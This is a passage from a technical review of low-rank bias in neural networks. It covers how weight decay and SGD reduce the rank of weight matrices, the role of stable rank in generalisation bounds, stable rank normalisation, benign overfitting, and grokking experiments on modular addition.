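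The predicted trends still appear in experiments. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, which consists mostly of convolutions, on CIFAR-10. They divided each weight matrix by its norm and counted the singular values above 0.001. The average count across layers fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay, but without weight decay, batch size had little effect. Fully connected networks, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer showed the same pattern. The bound is far above the largest possible rank of these layers, so it cannot explain the size of the effect. Something else, such as different examples producing similar gradients, must explain much of it.

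Galanti and colleagues also compared ResNet-18 networks that had all fitted their training images perfectly. Those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy. But batch size also changes the noise in training, so this comparison doesn't show that lower rank caused the higher accuracy. In the published version, *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), they call the effect on test performance "noticeable, yet marginal".

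### The cost of a direction in a deep network

Weight decay can also lower rank without small batches, because spreading a matrix over several layers changes which matrices have a small penalty. In a linear network with L layers, the sum of squared weights needed to produce a singular value σ is smallest when each layer contributes an equal factor, σ^(1/L). That singular value then adds σ^(2/L) to each layer's sum of squared weights. Each layer's total is therefore σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …, which is the numerator of the p-stable rank with p = 2/L.

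| Layers L | Cost per layer of σ = 1 | Cost per layer of σ = 0.01 | Cost per layer of the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.10 | 5.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 4.47 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Removing a weak direction from a single layer barely reduces the weight-decay penalty. In a deep network, it reduces the penalty almost as much as removing a strong one, and as depth grows, the penalty per layer approaches the rank. The case L = 2 occurs inside every transformer. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald point out in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that attention layers multiply their key and query matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Weight decay on the two matrices therefore penalizes the nuclear norm of their product.

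With three or more layers, a direction that has shrunk far enough cannot recover. Adding the penalty to the growth law gives

dσ/dt = L σ^(2−2/L) g − 2λLσ.

The second term is larger whenever σ^(1−2/L) is below 2λ/g. For L = 3, g = 1 and λ = 0.1, every singular value below 0.008 decays to zero. *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) proves a consequence of this for matrix completion. The regularised loss has separate local minima of different ranks, and the randomness of SGD can move the network from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but the probability of the reverse jump is zero.

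These one-way jumps can move a network out of solutions whose rank is too high. They may be rare in practice, because the trap is tiny at ordinary settings. With λ = 0.0005 in the same example, σ would have to fall below one billionth. Even if a jump has a non-zero probability, it may take a very long time to happen. The theorem applies at every rank, so the jumps could in principle also take a network below the rank it needs.

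Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extends the idea of cost to ReLU-like networks, which requires a definition of rank for nonlinear functions. Jacot offers two:

- The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly.
- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can pass through a layer of k numbers, so that f(x) = h(g(x)) and g(x) has k components.

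For a linear function, the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank both equal the ordinary rank. In general, the Jacobian rank is at most the bottleneck rank and can be smaller. An example is a function that maps each point of a flat ring onto a closed loop around the middle of the ring. Its Jacobian rank is 1 because the output can move only along the loop, but its bottleneck rank is 2 because no continuous function can encode each position on the loop as a single number from which that position can be recovered.

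A deep network can represent a function of bottleneck rank k by computing g in its first few layers and h in its last few. The layers in between only have to copy k numbers forward, which adds k per layer to the sum of squared weights. As depth grows, these layers account for most of the sum. Jacot proves that the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by the depth, approaches a value between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank.

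This preference can produce a function whose rank is too low. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set without contradictory labels. It projects the inputs onto a line, keeping them distinct, and then bends the line through the required outputs. The best solution for a very deep network therefore has a rank of approximately 1, whatever the rank of the true function. Linear networks are less prone to this problem because a linear map whose rank is too low usually can't fit the data.

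More data reduce the danger of fitting with too low a rank. A network with L layers can fit N examples through a single number, which is a rank-1 fit, with a representation cost of at most L + C_N. If the true rank k is above 1, C_N grows without limit as N increases. For the true function, the bound is kL + C, where C does not depend on N. If k = 3, C = 50 and C_N = 1,050, for example, the rank-1 bound is lower only beyond 500 layers. Because both are upper bounds, comparing them suggests a range of suitable depths but does not prove where it ends.

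Timor and colleagues show that when a deep enough ReLU network fits the data with the smallest possible weights, the ratio of σ₁ to the Frobenius norm, averaged over the weight matrices, is close to 1, so most layers have a stable rank near 1. Their positive result and Jacot's describe the best solution under a penalty, but neither proves that training finds it.

### Similar examples, similar gradients

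Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* that the batch-size bound is uninformative for large batches. They replace the batch size in the bound with a number of clusters and consider points that training could reach. Their argument starts at a stationary point, where the gradients of the weight-decay penalty and the unpenalised loss cancel. Each layer's weight matrix is then proportional to the gradient of the unpenalised loss over the whole training set.

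Suppose that the inputs to some earlier layer have collapsed onto K distinct points, one for each class. The gradient is then a sum of only K different rank-one matrices, so every later weight matrix has rank at most K. If the clusters are merely tight, replacing each feature vector with the centre of its cluster changes the gradient slightly. The first-order changes cancel, because deviations from a centre add up to zero, and the remaining error depends on squared distances. The result is

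distance of W from the nearest matrix of rank K or less ≤ M V / λ,

where V is the mean squared distance of the examples from their cluster centres, taking features and labels together, and M measures how sharply the gradient curves. (Differentiating the penalty λ‖W‖² gives 2λW, so the bound would hold with 2λ in the denominator as well.) If M stays the same, halving the spread of the clusters reduces the bound to a quarter.

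This bound accounts for clustering, which Galanti and colleagues' count leaves out. Seventeen passes over 50,000 images produce 850,000 gradients, but if the images fall into ten tight groups, those gradients span only about ten directions. The bound still has practical weaknesses. Dividing by λ = 0.0005 multiplies the right-hand side by 2,000, M could be large, and SGD with a fixed learning rate never fully converges. The theorem also does not explain why the clusters form. Zangrando and colleagues prove separately that, under certain constraints on the network, solutions with fully collapsed classes have the smallest weights, so weight decay may cause both the clusters and the low rank.

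### Weight spectra in image, speech and language models

In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) examined whether ordinary networks behave as these theories predict. They trained a VGG-16 to classify CIFAR-10 images, a UNet to generate handwritten digits, an LSTM to recognise speech and a transformer to model text from Wikipedia. They used training settings from earlier work and recorded every singular value of the weight matrices throughout.

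Their "effective rank" is the spectral entropy of the unsquared singular values divided by the number of singular values. A flat spectrum scores 0.065 if it has 64 values and 0.012 if it has 512, so scores from layers of different sizes can't be compared. Changes over time within one layer are meaningful, and the measure fell during training in nearly all matrices of all four networks, though by different amounts in different layers. The largest singular values grew disproportionately fast, as they do in deep linear networks.

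The weak directions also mattered little for performance. When Yunis and colleagues removed the smaller half of the singular values from every weight matrix except the last, without retraining, all four networks performed nearly as well as before.

The linear theory's growth law assumes that the singular directions of neighbouring layers line up, but in these networks they were not aligned at the start. The strongest directions aligned weakly soon after training began, and this alignment then became more diffuse. So although large singular values also grow fastest in practical networks, the reason may be different.

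Yunis and colleagues then varied the weight decay, from 0 to 0.1 for VGG-16 and from 0 to 10 for the other three networks, which used a different optimiser. More decay lowered the ranks in every architecture, until at the strongest settings all the weights collapsed towards zero. In the transformer, strong decay also closely aligned the leading directions of neighbouring layers, even across nonlinearities, which brought the network closer to the linear theory's assumptions.

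Lower rank did not always mean better predictions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports that moderate weight decay can improve generalisation and that networks with very strong decay still generalise at a much lower rank. If lower rank directly improved generalisation, such large reductions should have brought further gains. It seems more likely that these networks had many directions they did not need, and that removing them had little effect.

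Yunis and colleagues also trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 twice, with true labels and then with random ones, using no weight decay and a constant learning rate. Both networks reached zero training error, but the middle layers of the one trained on true labels had a much lower effective rank. The leading directions of neighbouring layers stayed aligned with each other in that network, while in the one trained on random labels they aligned at first and then drifted apart.

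Because the architecture and optimiser were the same, the difference must come from the labels. Images of one class share features that a network can use for all of them, whereas random labels force it to treat similar images differently. The experiment therefore shows that rank depends on structure in the data. It can't show whether lowering a network's rank would help it generalise, because the network with random labels had nothing to generalise from.

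## What stable rank contributes to generalisation bounds

Experiments on trained networks show that low rank and good predictions sometimes occur together. A generalisation bound would offer something stronger, a proof that a network with certain measurable properties will do well on unseen data. Such a bound has the form

test error ≤ training error + complexity term,

and holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples. The complexity term shrinks as the number of examples m grows, and one can calculate it without test data. If it exceeds 1, the bound is vacuous, because no error rate can be above 100%.

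The simplest complexity term counts the classifiers that training could have produced. If there are N of them, then with probability 1 − δ the test error of each is at most its training error plus √(ln(N/δ)/(2m)), where m is the number of training examples. A classifier with 1,000 parameters, each stored as one of 256 values, belongs to a set of 256^1,000. With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the added term is 0.24. With 20,000 parameters it is 1.05, which makes the bound vacuous because error can't exceed 1. Modern networks have millions of weights, so a useful bound has to count far fewer classifiers than the number of weights implies, and stable rank is one way to do this.

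### Noise and signal in one layer

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) define a layer's noise sensitivity as the ratio of noise to signal in its output when independent noise of variance 1 is added to each coordinate of a unit-length input. As explained earlier, this ratio is at least the stable rank of the layer's weight matrix W. For an input x of any other length, they multiply the noise by ‖x‖, so the lower bound stays the same.

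The scale of the noise matters here. If the layer has n incoming numbers, the noise has, on average, n times the squared length of x. For noise of the same length as the input, the ratio is at least the stable rank divided by n. In the running example this is 1.375/4 = 0.34, so the layer can reduce the noise by up to two thirds relative to the signal. A matrix with n equal singular values can't reduce it at all. (Ipsen and Saibaba leave out the factor ‖x‖ when they restate the result, so their version holds only for inputs of length one.)

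Low stable rank makes noise suppression possible but does not guarantee it, because sensitivity also depends on the input's direction. The exact sensitivity is ‖x‖²(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/‖Wx‖², which in the running example is 1.375 for an input along the strongest direction and 22 for one along the weakest. Trained networks seem to have low sensitivity on their actual inputs. When Arora and colleagues injected noise with one tenth the norm of a layer's input into a VGG-19 image classifier, the relative error shrank rapidly in the layers above.

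### The compression argument

If a network tolerates small errors, a simpler network can imitate it. Arora and colleagues use this to bound the simpler network's test error. Suppose a network g with q parameters, each taking one of r values, reproduces every output of the trained network f on the m training examples to within γ. Then the test error of g is at most the margin error of f plus a term of order √(q log r / m). The margin error is the share of training examples whose margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, is at most γ.

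Stable rank limits how many parameters g needs. Take a layer A and drop every singular value smaller than δσ₁.

1. The error this causes, measured by its largest singular value, is at most δσ₁.
2. Each of the k singular values that remain is at least δσ₁, so their squares add up to at least kδ²σ₁².
3. That sum can't exceed σ₁² + σ₂² + …, so k is at most sr(A)/δ².

An h × h matrix of rank k can be described by 2hk numbers instead of h². In the running example, δ = 0.5 keeps two directions, and the formula's upper limit is 5.5.

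The remaining problem is the choice of δ. An error in one layer passes through the layers after it, and each can multiply the error by as much as its largest singular value, or spectral norm. To keep the total error below γ in a network of d layers, Arora and colleagues set δ to γ divided by 3d‖x‖ and by the product of all the spectral norms. Substituting this into sr(A)/δ² brings the squared product of the norms into the parameter count. For ten layers with spectral norm 2 and stable rank 20, and with ‖x‖ = γ = 1, the formula allows each layer a rank of 19 billion, which is no restriction on layers 1,000 units wide because their rank cannot exceed 1,000.

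### The PAC-Bayes argument

Arora and colleagues used this truncation to give a short new proof of an earlier bound. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) had derived that bound by perturbing the weights. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a randomly perturbed network. The complexity term depends on how far the distribution of perturbed weights is from a "prior" distribution chosen before seeing the data. Neyshabur and colleagues use a normal distribution around zero with variance s² as the prior, and add normal noise of the same variance to the trained weights. The distance between them is then the sum of the squared trained weights divided by 2s². If the network tolerates more noise, s² can be larger, which makes this distance smaller.

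The argument has three steps.

1. Rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm β. A ReLU network without biases still computes the same function, because only the product of the scales matters.
2. Find a safe noise level. Perturbing a layer by a matrix U changes the output by at most a constant times B · β^(d−1) · ‖U‖₂, where B is the largest input length and ‖U‖₂ is the spectral norm of U. Random noise in an h × h matrix has a spectral norm of roughly s√h, so s can be about γ/(dBβ^(d−1)√h), up to a logarithm.
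3. Divide the sum of squared weights by s². This produces β^(2d−2) times the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. Since a layer's squared Frobenius norm is β² times its stable rank, the result is β^(2d) times the sum of the stable ranks.

With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance of failure, the test error is therefore at most the margin error plus a constant times

√( [B² d² h ln(dh) · (‖W₁‖₂² ⋯ ‖W_d‖₂²) · (sr(W₁) + … + sr(W_d)) + ln(dm/δ)] / (γ² m) ).

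Restatements often alter this formula. Ipsen and Saibaba drop the squares from the spectral norms, and Arora and colleagues drop the square from the input length, although their choice of δ requires the square.

### Halving every stable rank

Halving all the stable ranks multiplies the main term by 1/√2, or about 0.71, at any depth, because they are summed under a square root. The norms are multiplied together, so halving all of them divides the main term by 2^d in a network of d layers. The table gives the main term for ten layers of width 1,000 and 50,000 training examples, with B = γ = 1, the unknown constant set to 1 and the small ln(dm/δ) term omitted.

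| Spectral norm of each layer | Stable rank of each layer | Main term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 62,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 44,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 14,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 61 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 |

Cutting each norm by 3.4% at the same margin would reduce the bound as much as halving every stable rank. The product of the norms matters only relative to the margin, so rescaling the weights alone does not help, because in a ReLU network without biases both shrink by the same factor. Every value in the table is vacuous, including the one for ten rank-one layers of norm 1.

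Neyshabur and colleagues ask when their bound improves on one based on the number of parameters. In the most favourable case, where the norms, input length and margin cancel out, the typical stable rank must be below h/d, which is 100 in this example. A large square matrix of independent normal entries has a stable rank of about h/4, so a random ten-layer network would not meet this condition, but a network with moderately concentrated spectra would. They acknowledge that a revised bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is always at least as good as theirs. The revised bound replaces the Frobenius norm with the sum of the lengths of the units' weight vectors, so stable rank is not the best quantity for bounds of this type.

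### Measuring how errors spread

Multiplying spectral norms covers the worst case, in which an error in one layer falls along the most sensitive direction of every later layer. Arora and colleagues' main theorem avoids this worst case. They compress each layer with random projections, so that the error resembles Gaussian noise, and then measure how the network responds to such noise on its training inputs. Instead of stable ranks, the resulting bound contains each layer's "cushion" μ, where 1/μ² is the layer's highest noise sensitivity on the training set. Like any noise sensitivity, 1/μ² is at least the stable rank, but it also depends on whether the inputs lie along the directions the layer amplifies most.

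The new theorem gave a much tighter bound. For a VGG-19 trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the closest earlier bound gave a complexity of about 10¹⁵. Under the new theorem, one late layer has about 23,000 effective parameters, compared with 2.4 million actual ones. But an early layer has 3.5 million effective parameters, six times its actual number and 70 times the number of training images, so the bound is still vacuous. These figures also omit logarithms and factors of depth.

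Cushions tracked generalisation in two simple comparisons. An AlexNet trained on correct labels had larger cushions than one trained on shuffled labels. In the VGG-19, the bound kept falling with the test error after the training error had almost reached zero. The theorem covers only the compressed network, but *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the bounds to the original network.

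### Bounds for low-rank layers

*On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio, 2024) instead assumes low-rank layers and proves a bound for ReLU networks with L layers, each of rank at most r and width at most h. For any single input, a ReLU network acts as a product of its weight matrices and diagonal matrices of zeros and ones, which switch units off or on. The rank of that product can't exceed the smallest rank of any layer, so rank factors need not multiply across layers in the bound. The table compares this bound with earlier ones, omitting the product of spectral norms and the factor 1/√m that they share.

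| Bound | Growth | Value for L = 10, r = 10, h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues (2018) | √L · r^(L/2) | 316,000 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | √(L³rh) | 3,160 |
| Pinto and colleagues | C^L · L · r · √h | 3,160 · C¹⁰ |

Without the factor C^L, the new bound is tighter than that of Neyshabur and colleagues only when the rank is below the number of layers. C is an unspecified constant, and if it were 2, the factor would be 1,024 for a ten-layer network. Pinto and colleagues believe that C^L is an artefact of the proof, as a similar factor in an earlier bound turned out to be. The theorem also uses ordinary rank, and trained weight matrices nearly always have full rank, so applying it would require truncating them first and accounting for the resulting error.

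They draw a stronger conclusion for neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge to a single point. If a layer has rank 1, everything after it is a function of a single number, and the later layers add almost nothing to the bound. This applies to classification with two classes. With ten classes, collapsed layers have rank 9, so the theorem behind this conclusion does not apply.

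*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (El Harzli, Nam and colleagues, 2026) approaches generalisation through stability rather than by counting functions. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes its predictions, and stable algorithms generalise. The paper studies networks that fit labels of +1 and −1 exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Its theorem requires the early layers to form a stable sub-network and the next layer to have a stable rank very close to 1.

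A rank-one layer passes on only one number for each input. The remaining layers can multiply it by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative, and the training labels determine those constants. The number can't be close to zero for any training example, because later layers would then need large weights to reach ±1, and the weights are as small as possible. So if the early layers are stable, the whole network is too.

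A small counterexample shows why the low-rank layer matters. A three-layer network learns from one positive example at (1/2, 0) and one negative example at (0, 1/10). The strongest direction of the second layer responds only to the second coordinate, so the sub-network leading to it doesn't change when the positive example moves to (1/4, 0). But the network's output at (1/2, 0) jumps from 1 to 2. The second layer's stable rank is only 1.34 before the change and 1.54 after it, so "low-rank" has to mean almost exactly rank one. (El Harzli and colleagues define stable rank without the squares, so their values are the square roots of these.) The example shows only that the output is unstable, since the predicted class stays the same.

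The positive theorem also has demanding conditions. El Harzli and colleagues assume that the stable sub-network exists, which they leave as an open question, and that training finds the smallest possible weights. The guarantee weakens exponentially with depth. For example, if a ten-layer network can fit the data with layers of Frobenius norm at most 2, and the ninth layer has rank one, the bound on the change in the output is about 33,000 times the change in the sub-network.

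### Stable rank normalisation

A bound can motivate an experiment even when it is vacuous. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (Sanyal, Torr and Dokania, 2019) introduced a method that lowers stable rank directly during training. At every step, the method divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, computed by power iteration. It then keeps the largest singular value fixed and shrinks all the others by a common factor until the stable rank reaches a target. To lower the running example's stable rank from 1.375 to 1.2, the method would first rescale the singular values to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, then multiply the last three by 0.73.

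The natural comparison is with spectral normalisation, which only divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Sanyal and colleagues report these test accuracies for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 72.4% |
| Spectral normalisation | 71.5% |
| Stable rank normalisation | 73.2% |

Limiting stable rank raised accuracy by 1.7 points over spectral normalisation and 0.8 points over standard training. It also gave the best accuracy on four other architectures, apart from a near tie with spectral normalisation in one AlexNet setting. The normalised networks fitted random labels less well, which Sanyal and colleagues take as a sign of less memorisation. Slower training would also produce this result, because they trained all networks of the same architecture for the same number of epochs.

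They found similar gains in generative adversarial networks, where a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. On CIFAR-10, limiting the discriminator's stable rank to 70% of its maximum raised the Inception score, a measure of image quality, from 8.22 to 8.53. At 10%, the discriminator could no longer separate real images from generated ones, and the score fell sharply.

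This is better evidence than a correlation, because the comparison with spectral normalisation changes little besides the stable rank. But the targets for the classifiers were 30% and 50% of the maximum, so a layer with 64 output channels could keep a stable rank of 19 or 32. The benefit therefore came from mild limits that left the stable rank fairly high. It is similar in size to the 1.3 points that Huh and colleagues gained on CIFAR-100 with a stable-rank penalty. Both results are far from the regime where the theorems about almost rank-one layers apply.

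### Vacuous bounds and failed predictions

A vacuous bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main set varied seven settings, such as depth, dropout and batch size, with three values for each. They trained every network to the same training loss and compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure orders every pair of networks correctly and −1 if it orders every pair wrongly.

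A bound based on the product of spectral norms, close to those of Neyshabur and Bartlett, scored −0.537, which means it ordered roughly three in four pairs wrongly. The score was negative for each of the seven settings and worst for depth, at −0.908. Deeper networks had smaller generalisation gaps in these experiments, but every extra layer adds a factor to the product. Jiang and colleagues also tested the bound's components separately, but the results were no better.

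Later tests have also cast doubt on such measures in general. For each of 24 measures, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) identifies at least one experimental setting in which the measure always predicts the wrong direction of change. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, and the measures it tests include the ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm.

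Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, raise a more basic objection. Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, so they must hold for every function in some set at the same time. Nagarajan and Kolter construct examples in which gradient descent generalises well, and then shrink the set as far as possible, to the classifiers that gradient descent produces with test error below a small ε. Even then, the uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and test error is above 1 − ε. Limiting stable rank could not lower the bound in these examples, because the set would still have to contain all those classifiers.

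There are reasonable replies to the negative result. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), it leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which is also one of the main causes of low rank. Arora and colleagues point out that their compression argument starts from a single network trained on a single training set, not from a set of functions fixed in advance.

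Jiang and colleagues' own data provide the most convincing reply. PAC-Bayes measures based on experiments that test how much noise a network tolerates, rather than on norm bounds, predicted the gap in the right direction. One that scales the noise to the size of each weight scored 0.365, and a related measure based on the worst perturbation scored 0.484. Jiang and colleagues also cite Dziugaite and Roy (2017), who obtained a non-vacuous bound by optimising a PAC-Bayes bound numerically. These results are consistent with the idea that robust networks generalise, but the formula that estimates robustness from spectral norms and stable ranks fails the tests.

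### Benign overfitting

A well-known result about linear regression seems to favour high rank. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) studies when a model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. It considers the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data. Overfitting is harmless for this solution only if the covariance matrix of the inputs has a few strong directions followed by a long tail of weak ones with a high effective rank.

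The tail gives the noise somewhere to go. Suppose that the tail has far more directions than there are training examples, n, and that its variances λᵢ add up to s. The tail parts of any two training inputs are then almost orthogonal, and each has a squared length of about s. To fit an error ε in one label, the model adds ε/s times that example's tail part to its weights. A new input is almost orthogonal to this addition, so its prediction barely changes. If the label noise has variance v, the n additions together give the prediction an extra variance of about

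v · n · (Σλᵢ²)/s² = v · n / PR,

where PR is the participation ratio of the tail. Estimating the k strong directions adds roughly v · k/n.

If there are 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1, and a tail of 100,000 equal directions with a total variance of 10, the noise adds about 1% of v through the tail and 1% through the strong directions. If the tail has the same total variance but only 2,000 equal directions, the formula gives 50% of v for the tail, but the true figure is about 100% because the tail parts are no longer nearly orthogonal. The matrix intrinsic dimension of the full covariance matrix is 20/1 = 20 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one.

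Benign overfitting doesn't contradict the bounds that are tighter when stable rank is low, because it concerns the inputs rather than the weights, whose stable rank appears in those bounds. For example, a linear regression with one output has a single-row weight matrix, whose stable rank is 1 however many directions the data occupy.

The two kinds of result are compatible even for a single covariance matrix. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the model recovers the true signal only if the matrix intrinsic dimension of the full covariance is small compared with n. The favourable spectrum therefore has a low intrinsic dimension for the whole matrix and a high one for its tail, as in the case with 100,000 weak directions. Without that tail, the model would have only ten directions, too few to fit 1,000 noisy labels exactly, but it would make a similarly small error without overfitting.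 So a long tail helps only when the model must fit the noise.

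## Whether falling rank causes generalisation: evidence from grokking

In ordinary training, a network fits its training data, improves on unseen data and loses rank over roughly the same period, so researchers can't tell from the training curves which change depends on which. In grokking, the network stays close to chance on unseen data for thousands of steps after fitting its training data, then generalises fairly suddenly. Researchers can therefore compare the timing of the fall in rank with both events. They can also force the rank down, or try to keep it high, and see whether the network generalises sooner or later.

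### Modular addition

Most of these experiments use addition modulo a prime number, often 97. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 96 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. The network trains on 20 to 35% of the 9,409 possible pairs and is tested on the rest, where guessing gives about 1% accuracy.

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained 30 one-layer transformers on this task with strong weight decay. All 30 memorised their training pairs within 250 steps. One never generalised, and the other 29 reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

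The task has a known low-rank solution. For each of a few frequencies, the network places every number at an angle on a circle, then uses trigonometric identities to get the angle of a + b from the angles of a and b. Each frequency takes two directions, a cosine and a sine. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers relied on about four frequencies, so about eight directions should be enough. Low rank at the end of training is therefore expected, and only the timing of the fall in rank and the effects of interventions can be evidence about whether it causes generalisation.

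### The claim that rank and test loss fall together

Yunis and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. When they trained it on 30% of the pairs with strong weight decay, they report that the validation loss dropped "precisely" when all the weight matrices became low-rank. Without weight decay, neither happened during training. When they trained on 90% of the pairs without weight decay, the network had low-rank weights and generalised without a long delay.

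Low rank and generalisation went together in all these runs, but weight decay or extra data could have produced both. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which DeMoss and colleagues induced grokking by adding a penalty on the spectral entropy of the weight matrices to the training loss. Pressure towards low entropy can therefore help a network generalise, but this result does not show that falling entropy plays the same role when weight decay is the only pressure.

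### Feature entropy before generalisation

Truong and colleagues looked at features instead of weights. Every 200 steps, they computed the spectral entropy of the covariance matrix of a transformer's 128 penultimate features and divided it by log 128. Over ten runs, this normalised entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%. This corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 44 to 19. They report that the entropy dropped below 0.609 before generalisation in all ten runs, by an average of 1,020 steps.

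This lead is less certain than it seems. The threshold of 0.609 is the average entropy at generalisation, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since the entropy declined steadily, a run that generalised at 0.654 did so before reaching the threshold. Truong and colleagues also measured the 1,020 steps from the first time the entropy fell by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps, not from when it crossed the threshold.

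An accuracy of 99% also marks the end of the transition. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers already had a test accuracy of around 60% some 900 steps before they reached 95%. If Truong and colleagues' networks improved at a similar pace, they were already generalising to many pairs when their entropy began to fall sharply.

The entropy also drifted downwards for thousands of steps before that, while test accuracy was still near chance. Truong and colleagues used this drift to forecast when a run would grok. The entropy's distance from the threshold explained about half of the variance in the remaining time, compared with 7% for the norm of the weights. Their quoted forecasting error of 4.1% applies just before generalisation, when a forecast is of little use. The 95% interval for a single run extends about 6,000 steps either way, in runs that took 14,360 steps on average.

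The drift seems to reflect the network building its solution. As the entropy fell, the strongest feature directions came to resemble sine and cosine waves in a + b, and the correlation between the two trends averaged −0.82. This correlation is a good reason to monitor feature entropy, but the fall in entropy could be a by-product of the waves forming.

### Blocking the fall

To test for a causal role, Truong and colleagues tried to stop the entropy from falling. At each training step, they mixed 10% of another example's features into each example's own and trained the network on both the mixed and the original features. All ten runs still generalised, but they took 5,020 steps longer on average. The p-value was 0.044 in a one-sided test, so a two-sided test would give roughly 0.09.

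Mixing might have delayed generalisation by changing the size of the weights. To check this, Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 new runs, rescaling the weights throughout to match the norm of the unmixed networks. Of these runs, 28 generalised, on average 8,304 steps later than the unmixed ones (p = 0.00005). A difference in norm therefore does not explain the delay. But rescaling the weights at every step could itself slow training, and they did no runs with rescaling alone.

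A larger problem is that mixing does not directly raise the entropy. If z and z′ are the centred features of two unrelated examples, each with covariance C, then 0.9z + 0.1z′ has covariance 0.81C + 0.01C = 0.82C. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the normalised entropy does not change. Mixing can affect the entropy only by changing what the network learns. It also makes the training task harder, which may explain the delay.

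The outcome also counts against the idea that low entropy is necessary for generalisation. Truong and colleagues write that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold. If that was true throughout, all ten networks generalised without their entropy crossing the threshold.

Low entropy is not sufficient either. Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers, on addition modulo 41. Its feature entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far lower than in any of the transformers, yet its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Its features had concentrated on directions that barely resembled the waves that solve the task. Truong and colleagues suggest that MLPs lack the right inductive bias, but Mehendale and Chopra trained MLPs that grokked in every run, so this can't be true of MLPs in general.

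Truong and colleagues report a correlation of −0.248 between weight norm and feature entropy, but the printed 95% confidence interval, −0.049 to 0.050, is impossible because it excludes the estimate. With about 1,550 measurements, an interval around −0.248 would run from about −0.29 to −0.20. The printed interval fits a correlation of zero. Even the corrected interval would be too narrow, because successive measurements from the same run are not independent. The error does not affect the intervention.

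### Weight rank after generalisation

Mehendale and Chopra measured the effective rank of weights, using Roy and Vetterli's definition. Their main measurements are of the first matrix in the transformer's feedforward block, which has a maximum rank of 128.

Weight decay caused the early fall in effective rank, which has nothing to do with grokking. It multiplied the weights by 0.999 at each step, so by step 4,000 the random initial weights had shrunk to 2% of their original size. Because these weights were spread over all directions, their decay alone lowered the effective rank to about 60% of its starting value. Mehendale and Chopra therefore analysed only the second fall.

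The second fall in rank tracked generalisation closely. It was steepest about 900 steps after a network reached 95% test accuracy, whether that happened at step 6,500 or step 21,000. If memorisation had triggered the fall, it would have come at about the same step in every run. The fall began on average 1,900 steps before the 95% mark, but test accuracy was already 34% by then. About 63% of the fall came after the 95% mark.

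From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank fell by 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15 to 23% in seven that memorised without grokking. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay than the networks that grokked, which alone could explain the smaller fall. The seventh had the same weight decay as the networks that grokked, and its rank fell by 15%.

A comparison at step 10,000 avoids part of this problem. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions held 99% of the matrix's squared size. The 12 networks that had already grokked needed 43 on average, and the 17 that would grok later needed 77, close to the 84 needed by the one network that never grokked. The successful networks therefore had not reached low rank in advance.

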